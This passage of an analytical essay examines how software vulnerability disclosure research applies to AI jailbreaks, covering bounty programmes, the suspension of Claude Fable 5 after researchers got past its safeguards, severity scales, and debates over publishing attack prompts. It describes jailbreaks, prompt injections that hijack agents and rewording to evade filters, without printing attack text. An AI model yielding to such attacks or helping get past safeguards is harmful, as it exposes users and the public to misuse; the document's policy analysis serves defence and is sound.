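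The flaws in the two groups may also have differed from the start, because the finders chose how to disclose them. If people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, the comparison understates how much full disclosure helps attackers. If people who publish at once tend to attach working exploit code, the code rather than the timing may explain some of the early attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham could control for the characteristics listed in the database, but not for a finder's unrecorded reasons. An intrusion detection system also usually needs a rule to recognise an attack, so if full disclosure lets security companies write the rule sooner, attacks will seem to begin sooner.

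Full disclosure made a bigger difference when people were reporting many flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately concentrate on these periods, when security staff have to divide their attention. In answer to a question at the 2011 talk, the speaker said the data did not support disclosing every flaw immediately. However, Mitra and Ransbotham don't conclude that private reporting is always better.

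### When a secret flaw becomes public

Both groups of flaws in that study eventually became public, so it can't show what would have happened if they had stayed secret. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) looked at flaws that attackers were using before anyone disclosed them.

For each published flaw, the researchers found the names of viruses and worms that exploited it, then looked up the digital fingerprints of those malicious files in reports from Symantec's antivirus products. Symantec also had a record of programs that consenting customers had downloaded since February 2008, including those not yet known to be harmful. If one of the malicious files appeared in that record before the flaw became public, someone had been exploiting the flaw in secret.

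A search of 11 million Windows computers found 18 flaws that attackers had secretly exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. The exceptions included the flaw behind the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected.

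After disclosure, the number of different malicious files exploiting these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day. Bilge and Dumitras describe this as an increase in attacks of up to 100,000-fold, and think criminals were copying proven exploits into other malware.

The direction of this change is more convincing than its size. The number of different files does not measure the number of victims, and criminals can repackage one exploit many times, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole rise. Their method also missed early files that Symantec's antivirus software never recognised, which would make the period before disclosure look quieter than it was. The flaws studied were ones attackers already knew how to use, so a typical flaw might attract far less interest.

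Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, separated the effects of publishing a flaw from those of patching it. Their data came from the Honeynet Project, which runs decoy computers to attract and record attacks.

| Event | Attacks on the flaw |
|---|---|
| The flaw stays secret | Rise slowly |
| Someone publishes it | Fall rapidly as time passes |
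| The maker patches a flaw that was already public | Fall, then gradually rise |
| The maker patches a flaw that was still secret | Jump, then gradually fall |

On average, patched flaws attracted more attacks than either secret flaws or public ones without a patch. Attacks jumped after a patch for a secret flaw came out, which fits the old suspicion that attackers study patches to learn which flaws they fix. Users who are slow to install the patch are then more exposed than before.

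The rapid fall after publication doesn't necessarily conflict with the huge increase that Bilge and Dumitras found, because attacks can jump on the day of publication and then decline. The two studies also measured different things, since one tracked attempts on decoys and the other malicious files on customers' computers.

Rescorla's condition for disclosure compares the harm from secret attacks with the harm from public ones. Most of the secret attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found reached few computers, which supports Rescorla's guess that secret attacks do less damage in total. But the number of victims may understate the harm. For example, one of the 18 flaws was among the four that Stuxnet used against industrial control systems.

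Early disclosure can also hurt attackers who hoard exploits. Bilge and Dumitras cite a report that buyers of secret exploits sometimes pay in instalments and stop when a patch appears, so a seller paid this way loses income when someone else discloses the flaw.

### Whether publicity speeds up patches

Supporters of full disclosure argue that embarrassment makes companies fix flaws faster. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

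The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data from 2001 to 2003 that the same researchers had released. In the raw data, patches took longer for publicly disclosed flaws than for privately reported ones. The post suggests that this is because people report the most serious flaws privately and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that private reporting makes patches take about 35% longer.

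That conclusion appears to rest on a misreading. The model in the post estimates how likely a patch is to appear at each moment, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch. The coefficient for private reporting, averaged over years and severity, is positive. If the post describes its variables correctly, privately reported flaws got patches sooner even after the adjustment. But the result varies by year and reverses for flaws of average severity in 2003, and the author calls the model's quality very poor. The reanalysis therefore doesn't support the original estimate and is a reason to be cautious about it.

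Pressure to patch can also come from other companies. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that several vendors shared and found that patching times depended on both direct rivals and companies in other markets with the same flaw. One vendor's patch may reveal the flaw in the others' products, so they have good reason to hurry.

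Disclosure doesn't guarantee a quick patch. Bilge and Dumitras cite research that found Microsoft and Apple had both left some flaws unpatched 180 days after disclosure.

### Choosing a deadline

If secrecy lets vendors delay patches and immediate publication exposes users, the best policy may be to give vendors a deadline. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) work out how long it should be in *Optimal policy for software vulnerability disclosure*. In their model, a coordinator acting for society decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and the vendor, knowing the deadline, decides when to release a patch.

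Patching a flaw faster costs the vendor more. Users lose something each day the flaw remains, and more once it is public. The vendor bears only part of these losses, for example through lost sales, so it usually takes longer than would be best overall. The coordinator can hurry the vendor by shortening the disclosure deadline.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that releasing a patch on day τ costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by τ, or $60,000 on day 60 and $30,000 on day 120. Users lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day while it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

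With no deadline, the vendor minimises 3,600,000/τ + 250τ by choosing a τ of 120 days. The best τ for everyone is 60 days, which minimises 3,600,000/τ + 1,000τ. Once the flaw is public, the vendor's share of the losses rises to $2,500 a day and the same calculation gives 38 days, so no deadline can make this vendor work faster than that.

| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
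|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $40,000 | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | Day 38 | $95,000 | $109,000 | $204,000 |
| Immediate publication | Day 38 | $95,000 | $379,000 | $474,000 |

In this example, a deadline that is too short does much more damage than one that is too long, but that result depends on the numbers. If secret attacks cost users $4,000 a day instead of $1,000, the best deadline drops to 38 days, and leaving the vendor without a deadline becomes expensive compared with setting a well-chosen one.

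The example also assumes that the patch protects everyone on the day it arrives. When users install patches slowly, as the decoy data suggest many did, losses continue after the vendor releases the patch. Arora, Telang and Xu extend their model to patches of varying quality and find that a longer deadline doesn't always produce a better patch.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is dangerous only if an attacker has found or will find it. Two large studies from 2017 report very different rates of rediscovery.

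*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, draws on rare access to a private collection of more than 200 exploits. It estimates that outsiders had found and publicly disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the collection after a year. The figure was below 1% over 90 days and about 40% over the full 14 years of data.

In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in software including Firefox, Chrome and Android. They estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

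The two studies looked at different flaws and counted different events. RAND studied a private collection, whose owners probably keep flaws that others are unlikely to find, since those stay useful. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if the second finder made it public, so it would have missed a spy agency or criminal who kept quiet. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted repeated reports about popular products, many of whose makers pay people for finding flaws. Those people search the same code at the same time, often with the same tools, so their discoveries overlap.

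The right rediscovery rate to assume for a newly found flaw probably depends on how ordinary the flaw is. Under Rescorla's condition, a 5.7% chance of hostile rediscovery justifies disclosure only if secret attacks would do more than 16 times as much harm as public ones. At a 20% chance, the threshold is four times as much harm. If others rediscover 5.7% of the remaining flaws each year, they will have found about a quarter after five years, and the threshold falls to about three times.

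### Exploits written by AI

After a flaw is published, somebody must still write an exploit before attackers can use it. Bilge and Dumitras found that attackers exploited 42% of the flaws within 30 days of disclosure, among those from 2008 to 2011 that they began exploiting only after disclosure. Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* reports that decoy machines recorded attacks on one network product within six days of the exploit code's release.

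Organised groups of attackers were speeding up before AI could do much of this work. Mandiant, Google's security-response business, estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Later reductions therefore can't all be due to AI.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 vulnerable systems, with and without the public description of each flaw. The agent exploited 13 with the description. Without the description, it exploited only one, although it correctly identified the flaw in five cases. Besides telling the agent where to look, the description seems to have kept it from abandoning the right approach or wasting effort on others.

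The test covered only 15 flaws, but the difference between exploiting 13 and exploiting one on the same systems is very unlikely to be chance. The result supports the idea that public records help most when readers can use a finding they couldn't have made themselves. The records didn't help the other models in the test, which exploited none of the flaws even with the descriptions.

GPT-4 is now outdated, and the gap has probably changed. In August 2025, the security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported an AI system that produced working exploits from published flaws in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each. A defender who needs even a day to install a patch can't finish before such a system has a working exploit. But stronger models also find more flaws without any description, which makes each published description less useful. AI may therefore shorten the time between publication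 and attack while reducing the number of attacks that depend on publication.

Clubic (November 2026), in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of known flaws, roughly the same share as before.

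A stable share of a much larger total still means more exploited flaws. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The share for 2026 may also rise later, because attackers haven't had long to exploit the newest flaws. But most recorded flaws are evidently of little use to attackers, regardless of what AI can do. Writing an exploit is only worthwhile if enough valuable systems have the flaw and the attacker has no easier way in.

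If Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about busy periods still holds, 2026 is a bad year for immediate disclosure, because defenders have twice as many reports to sort through while attackers need to find only the few that are useful to them.

### Is there a specific fix?

How much of this applies to AI depends on what defenders can do once they know about an attack. A software patch usually corrects a particular mistake in the code. A working patch stops every exploit that relies on that mistake, however the attacker disguises it. None of the 85,000 new malicious files a day in Bilge and Dumitras's data worked against a computer with the right patch.

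Developers can't trace a jailbreak to a faulty line of code and correct it. They retrain the model or add a filter, which makes an attack less likely to work but not impossible. A filter trained on attacks is closer to an antivirus signature than to a patch, because it recognises certain inputs but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The early end of attacks seen after full disclosure of software vulnerabilities may therefore not carry over to language models. An attacker blocked by a filter can try rewording the jailbreak before searching for a new flaw, which a patch would force them to do straight away.

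Some attacks on AI applications have specific fixes. If a prompt injection makes an email assistant send private data to a stranger, the developer can require the user's approval before the assistant sends any message. The injection may still fool the model, but it can no longer cause that harm. Evidence from ordinary software should be a better guide to these cases.

### Does the fix cover the whole class?

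Software patches are often narrow too, since fixing one mistake leaves similar mistakes elsewhere. But a patch almost completely closes the flaw it targets, whereas after a language model is repaired, close variants of the original attack often still work, as seen in the Tensor Trust logs and with reworded versions of old GPT-3.5 jailbreaks.

Unlike a software patch, however, retraining on one example can block many attacks that a filter has never seen, as Peng and colleagues found. If a company uses a public record in this way, one disclosure may remove a whole family of attacks. The total number of attacks could then fall, whereas Mitra and Ransbotham found no change. The benefit would be smaller against an attacker who keeps adapting, and nobody has yet measured it in the field.

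### Who installs it?

In the software studies, makers wrote patches that millions of users then had to install. Much of the harm after disclosure comes from the delay in installing them. A hosted chatbot has no such delay and no public patch for attackers to study, so the jump in attacks that Arora, Nandkumar and Telang saw after makers patched secret flaws should be smaller for hosted chatbots.

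Cheaper repairs also justify shorter deadlines. In the simplified deadline example, making patches 100 times cheaper cuts the best deadline from 60 days to 6. A company that retrains its filter in less than a day, as Sangfor does, needs little time for the repair, though it may need longer to check that the new filter doesn't block ordinary customers.

However, hosts don't always fix their models quickly, and attackers can reuse a published jailbreak the same day, as some Tensor Trust players did. Publishing a jailbreak's full text before the host fixes the model therefore gives attackers a larger head start than publishing a description of a software flaw, unless AI has made an exploit for that flaw almost as easy to obtain.

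Operators may keep an old downloaded model because a newer one may behave differently in ways unrelated to security, which is a disadvantage compared with ordinary software. A disclosure deadline gives these operators time to prepare only if somebody warns them before the attack becomes public.

### Does the flaw recur in other makers' systems?

Ordinary software products share flaws when companies reuse the same components or follow the same standards. A coordinator can often work out which products contain the faulty component and warn their makers before the flaw becomes public. But when a jailbreak transfers between companies' models, the only way to find out which models are affected is to test them, and the results may change with each new version.

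Arora, Forman and colleagues' results suggest that AI companies, too, might respond faster when they know that rivals have the same weakness, but someone has to tell them. If a company quietly fixes its own hosted model, attackers learn nothing from the fix, but other companies have no reason to check their own models for the weakness. A public software patch at least alerts everyone who shares the flaw.

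The risk is greatest when an attack works on a strong, well-defended model, because such attacks transferred best in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. If the maker of the strongest model publishes such an attack as soon as its own fix is ready, its customers are safe from that text, but its competitors' customers are in the same position as users of unpatched software on the day of full disclosure.

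## How AI flaws are reported and published

Someone who finds a jailbreak can tell the model's maker, other AI companies, a government or the public, and the order matters. In ordinary software, makers and researchers argued about this for decades before most of them accepted a compromise, and AI companies have adopted only parts of it.

### How software reached a compromise

Software makers could ignore private reports, so some researchers turned to full disclosure and others went through a coordinator. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports since 1988. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it receives reports, arranges fixes with all the affected makers during an embargo and then publishes an advisory, so no single maker can suppress a finding indefinitely.

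Under the norms that emerged, finders usually waited a few months before publishing a flaw and could privately warn other affected companies in the meantime. Makers had a reason to fix the flaw quickly, because the finder could publish without their permission once the wait was over. Companies with bug bounties also paid finders, but some required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement first, so they could no longer publish without permission. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would accept such terms just to tell an organisation about its own faults.

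Programmes for reporting jailbreaks are recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was about to test an invitation-only programme that would pay for universal jailbreaks.

### Who accepts reports of jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article of August 2026 gives the fullest account of how AI companies handle these reports, but both authors are parties to the dispute. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies and writes from that experience. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and would probably benefit from the reforms the article proposes. FAR.AI had launched a public ranking of safeguards five days before the article appeared. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports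 that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

The companies' own pages confirm much of the article and correct it in places. OpenAI and Anthropic offer the clearest routes.

| Route | Who can use it | Reward | What the finder may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Nothing, under an NDA |
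| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Paid | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Findings, once the two sides agree on timing |
| Anthropic, email address for jailbreaks | Anyone | None stated | Unclear |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts every prompt, answer, finding and message under an NDA, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say. They also ask for programmes that run all year instead of for a month or two, but OpenAI had already made that change for biology. On 9 July, it made its temporary bounty permanent, with rolling applications, and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

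OpenAI also launched a public bounty for safety problems in March (OpenAI, 2026). It excludes jailbreaks, though the company may consider a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific remedy. It accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's AI agent, provided that the attack works at least half the time. An injection that works on four attempts in ten doesn't qualify, even though a criminal could send it to thousands of people. In November, OpenAI raised the top payment in its bug bounty to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), which is more than three times what it pays for a universal biology jailbreak.

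Anthropic invites anyone who finds a jailbreak to email the details to a dedicated address, although its bug bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem, at least for Anthropic, when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. The sender's protection is less clear. In the policy, Anthropic promises to reply within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules, but it wrote the policy for flaws in code and infrastructure and doesn't say whether those promises cover jailbreaks. This matters because trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks its maker's terms of use.

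According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting flaws. Google says that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could flag a particular answer but not describe a method, and they received no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's reason, since a filter can learn to block a class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google may be right that such a filter leaves the model's underlying weakness in place, but that is no reason to refuse a report that would improve the filter.

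Even when a company accepts reports of jailbreaks, its own staff decide how serious each one is, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this tempts companies to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over how serious a flaw was led to one of the most capable AI models being taken offline. Anthropic had released the model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

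Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only got the model to do routine defensive work, which the safeguards block as a precaution.

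The company nonetheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

If Anthropic is right, customers lost access to the model for 19 days over a finding that gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The examples in a report also show only what the researchers tried, so the technique may be able to do more. Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, but it doesn't establish how serious this jailbreak was.

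Anthropic then opened its reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise its terms, which require no NDA and let finders report the same jailbreak to other companies. They think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly than those involving weapons because it was under more outside pressure, rather than because the risks differ. Another possible reason is that a model's instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous after the company fixes the jailbreak, whereas software makers can patch a flaw that a model has found. This would justify keeping the model's answers secret permanently, but not hiding the fact that somebody found a jailbreak.

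### A scale for severity

Security staff can rate ordinary software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Nothing similar existed for jailbreaks when the government acted against Fable 5. After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level represents a jailbreak several times as serious as the one below. An assessor adds up scores for four things:

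- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest level whatever its other scores. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum level. The assessor can assign a higher level, for example if no quick repair exists, but not a lower one.

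Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that produces the same finding today scores zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. Shevlane and Dafoe also begin by asking what attackers would have had anyway. By this reasoning, the Amazon finding ranks low if Anthropic's comparison with other models is sound.

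The discoverability score counts publication toward a jailbreak's severity. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero, and the same technique gets the full score once somebody posts it online. But the company can't know whether an attacker has found the same jailbreak independently. If attackers are likely to find it, a low score for a confidential report could lead staff to delay a repair they should make at once.

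The Frontier Model Forum has since proposed its own rating, modelled on CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the rating covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A common scale lets companies and governments compare findings, but doesn't stop a company from rating flaws in its own models too leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let people who find flaws appeal to an independent assessor. Company leaders could overrule the assessor, but would have to report how often they did.

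### A report that nobody answered

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the company's address for problems with its models. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only reply was automated. This is one side's account, and someone at xAI may have read the email or acted on it without replying.

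If a company doesn't reply to a report of an ordinary software flaw, the finder can set a deadline and then publish. A working jailbreak for chemical weapons is too dangerous to publish, so the company can ignore the report without much fear that a responsible finder will release the details. Coordinated disclosure depends on the threat of publication, which disappears for the most dangerous flaws. Ten months later, Barton-Cooper instead publicised the lack of a reply, without revealing the technique.

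Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also ignore reports because a record that they knew of a danger could help people sue them. Legal scholars have warned about this incentive, but the article gives no evidence that it explains xAI's silence.

Publicly announced jailbreaks can be disputed or hard to verify. Soon after Fable 5's launch, Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have bypassed its restrictions with the help of several AI agents. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a true jailbreak because it hadn't beaten the separate classifiers that guard subjects such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. In July, Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. Withholding a jailbreak keeps it from people who would copy it, but also prevents everyone else from checking whether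 the claim is real or exaggerated. An independent body could test such a claim in private and publish only the result.

### What to release, to whom and when

| Rule | What the finder releases | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | The full attack | Everyone | At once |
| Technique without text | A description and test results | Everyone | At once or after a repair |
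| Embargo | The full attack, then a public report | The maker, then everyone | After a fix or an agreed delay |
| Graded access | More detail for some groups than for others | Developers, governments and approved researchers, with a summary for the public | As soon as each group qualifies |
| Permanent secrecy | The full attack | The maker | The public never receives it |

Researchers can combine these rules. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that uses an embargo for security vulnerabilities and a case-by-case decision for other flaws. The policy defines a security vulnerability as a flaw that people widely agree is undesirable, that malicious users could soon use to do real harm, and that has a specific, feasible technical fix. For these vulnerabilities, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within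 60 days, unless the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw and both sides agree to wait longer.

Most problems with how models behave fall into Transluce's other category, behavioural flaws. These include flattery, deception and bad responses to people with mental health problems. A developer may have no quick fix for them, and early publication can help customers choose a safer product without giving criminals anything useful. In such cases, an embargo would mainly protect the developer's reputation.

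Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities because they are so dangerous, but a strict reading of the third condition would exclude the many that have no specific fix. Transluce's exceptions partly address this problem by letting it withhold details that would mostly help attackers, especially for open-weight models.

Transluce may withhold some of the attack texts from the developer and use them to test a fix. A developer that saw every text could block exactly those and leave close variants working. Transluce may also deny advance warning to companies that retaliate against researchers or offer them no legal protection. This gives it some leverage over a company that ignores reports, though it can't safely use that leverage for a chemical weapons jailbreak.

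Barton-Cooper and Gleave's main proposal is an independent clearinghouse, a version of CERT/CC for AI. It would check the identity of people who report jailbreaks, grade their findings by a common standard, and warn all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, these people could describe their work publicly and receive a reward from a fund that the companies pay into. The clearinghouse would also publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long they took to fix.

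Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that current NDAs leave it unclear whether someone who finds one may warn a second company. They ask members of the Frontier Model Forum to publish how much they use their information-sharing agreement, since outsiders can't currently tell.

Some of the infrastructure for reporting AI flaws already exists. In July 2026, the universities behind FLARE-AI released an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on AI companies choosing to respond. Anthropic has separately promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them.

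A clearinghouse would also create new risks. It would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, making it an attractive target for spies and criminals. It could also receive more reports than its staff can check. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google froze its bounty for open-source software after technology companies complained of a flood of poor AI-generated reports. A clearinghouse could require a working demonstration with each report, as Anthropic's bug bounty policy does. But a demonstration of a weapons jailbreak contains material that the clearinghouse would want as few people as possible to see.

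### The argument over publishing attacks

In November 2025, the security writer Disesdi Susanna Cox criticised professional testers who post collections of attack prompts online. Cox argues that publishing successful prompts doesn't help defenders, because no patch exists for prompt injection. Blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves almost unlimited variants, and an attacker can keep changing any published prompt. Miessler (2025) quotes and answers this criticism in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*.

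Miessler replies that defences don't need to be perfect, and that stopping 50% to 90% of attacks is still a large reduction in risk. The size of that reduction depends on how many times an attacker can try. If a repair cuts an attack's success rate to 10% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times still has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Partial repairs are therefore much more useful when failed attempts set the attacker back, for example because the company closes accounts after a few blocked attempts.

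Supporters of publication also say that serious attackers already know these techniques. Miessler thinks that anyone planning large-scale attacks has long known how to build software that combines and varies prompts, and that AI keeps making this easier. Douglas McKee of Rapid7, the company behind the widely used public exploit collection Metasploit, makes a similar argument about ordinary software in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He argues that well-funded attackers write their own exploits, so withholding exploits mostly hurts defenders, who can use AI to turn a published one into detection rules within seconds.

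McKee concedes that published code also helps people who couldn't have written it. The article opens with an example from December 2025, when attackers used a public exploit for a flaw called React2Shell to target more than 50 organisations within hours. The claim that attackers already know is convincing when the attackers are experts, but anyone can copy a printed jailbreak. Miessler partly accepts this in practice, reporting that testers share techniques but don't publish the exact prompts that worked on customers. This answers the charge that testers betray their clients, but not Cox's objection to the libraries of other prompts they publish.

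Openness also makes it harder for companies to hide neglect. A company whose NDA covers even fixed jailbreaks can conceal how many it received and how long it took to fix them. Companies have a fair reason to keep a jailbreak secret until it is fixed, since publishing it earlier would expose users, but that reason no longer applies afterward. For jailbreaks that remain dangerous, they could publish the dates, severity and results of later tests without the text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes to NDAs along these lines, which would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let finders describe their work in general terms and warn governments and other companies.

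Outsiders also need evidence that a safeguard works, and they can rely on a company's own statistics only if they trust the company. They could learn more if independent testers had the original attacks and could run them again, as CAISI did with the safeguards on Fable 5. This would satisfy people who want the attacks kept private. Who should choose the testers is a harder question, because a company that picks them can leave out its critics.

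A critique in ICLR Blogposts questions whether the attacks in academic papers teach anyone anything, and asks authors to decide whether they have found a new kind of weakness or only a better attack on a known one. It argues that there is no value in another attack built on a fictional scenario, or in a small change that gets an old attack past the latest patch, because everyone already knows that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place. Researchers still test defences with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than the slightly improved versions that followed.

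Colleagues told the critique's author that even minor papers train new researchers and build a community that may later make breakthroughs, and that authors are bad judges of their own work's importance. The author largely accepts both points but would rather newcomers worked on more promising problems.

The critique is more about wasted effort than danger. But the case for printing attacks in full is also weakest for minor papers, because defenders learn little from them and unskilled readers can still copy the text. A paper that reveals a new kind of weakness may help defenders much more, but skilled attackers may also learn from it, so there is more reason to warn developers before publication.

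### Whether embargoes can still last

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and AI may be shortening that time. Jeremy Stanley, who handles security reports for open-source projects, raised this concern on an open-source security mailing list in April 2026. Stanley's projects were receiving a seemingly endless stream of reports of flaws that researchers had found with language models, and other people could find the same flaws the same way. People who discussed a secret flaw with a chatbot might also leak it, because the company could train later models on the conversation. Stanley was tempted to assume that any flaw found with AI was easy to rediscover, and to stop working on such flaws in secret.

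Dahlman (2026) defended embargoes in a reply in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. The list allows at most 14 days of secrecy, far less than it takes to train a large model, so leaks through training data are unlikely to matter much. Dahlman thought that even 90 days was probably too short for such leaks to be the main concern. The chance of rediscovery also depends on how much the search cost, since others can more easily find a flaw that a small model found on a home computer than one that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

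Dahlman also argued that AI has sped up the reporting of flaws more than the fixing of them. Dropping embargoes would turn every report into an emergency, and the interruptions would slow repairs further. A later reply, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026), pointed to Anthropic's suggestion that defenders also use AI to sort reports, remove duplicates and draft patches, though this is safe only if a project has thorough tests. Stanley would have avoided AI help with patches during an embargo, to prevent leaks. Maintainers may therefore have to choose between repairing a flaw faster and reducing the risk of a leak.

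Some organisations are shortening their embargoes instead of abandoning them. When Anthropic finds flaws in other makers' software, it aims to share the details with defenders after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for less serious ones. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, the 30-day limit replaces a 90-day limit and applies to flaws reported from January 2027.

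These policies concern flaws in code, but Dahlman's distinction is useful for jailbreaks too. An attacker with an automated search could probably rediscover the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI built from simple public techniques. A company that receives a report of such a jailbreak should assume that others have it and repair its model within days. A jailbreak that took an expert weeks of work is more likely to stay secret, so an embargo can give other companies time to test their models. But warning more companies makes a leak more likely, which is a reason to give them all the same short deadline.
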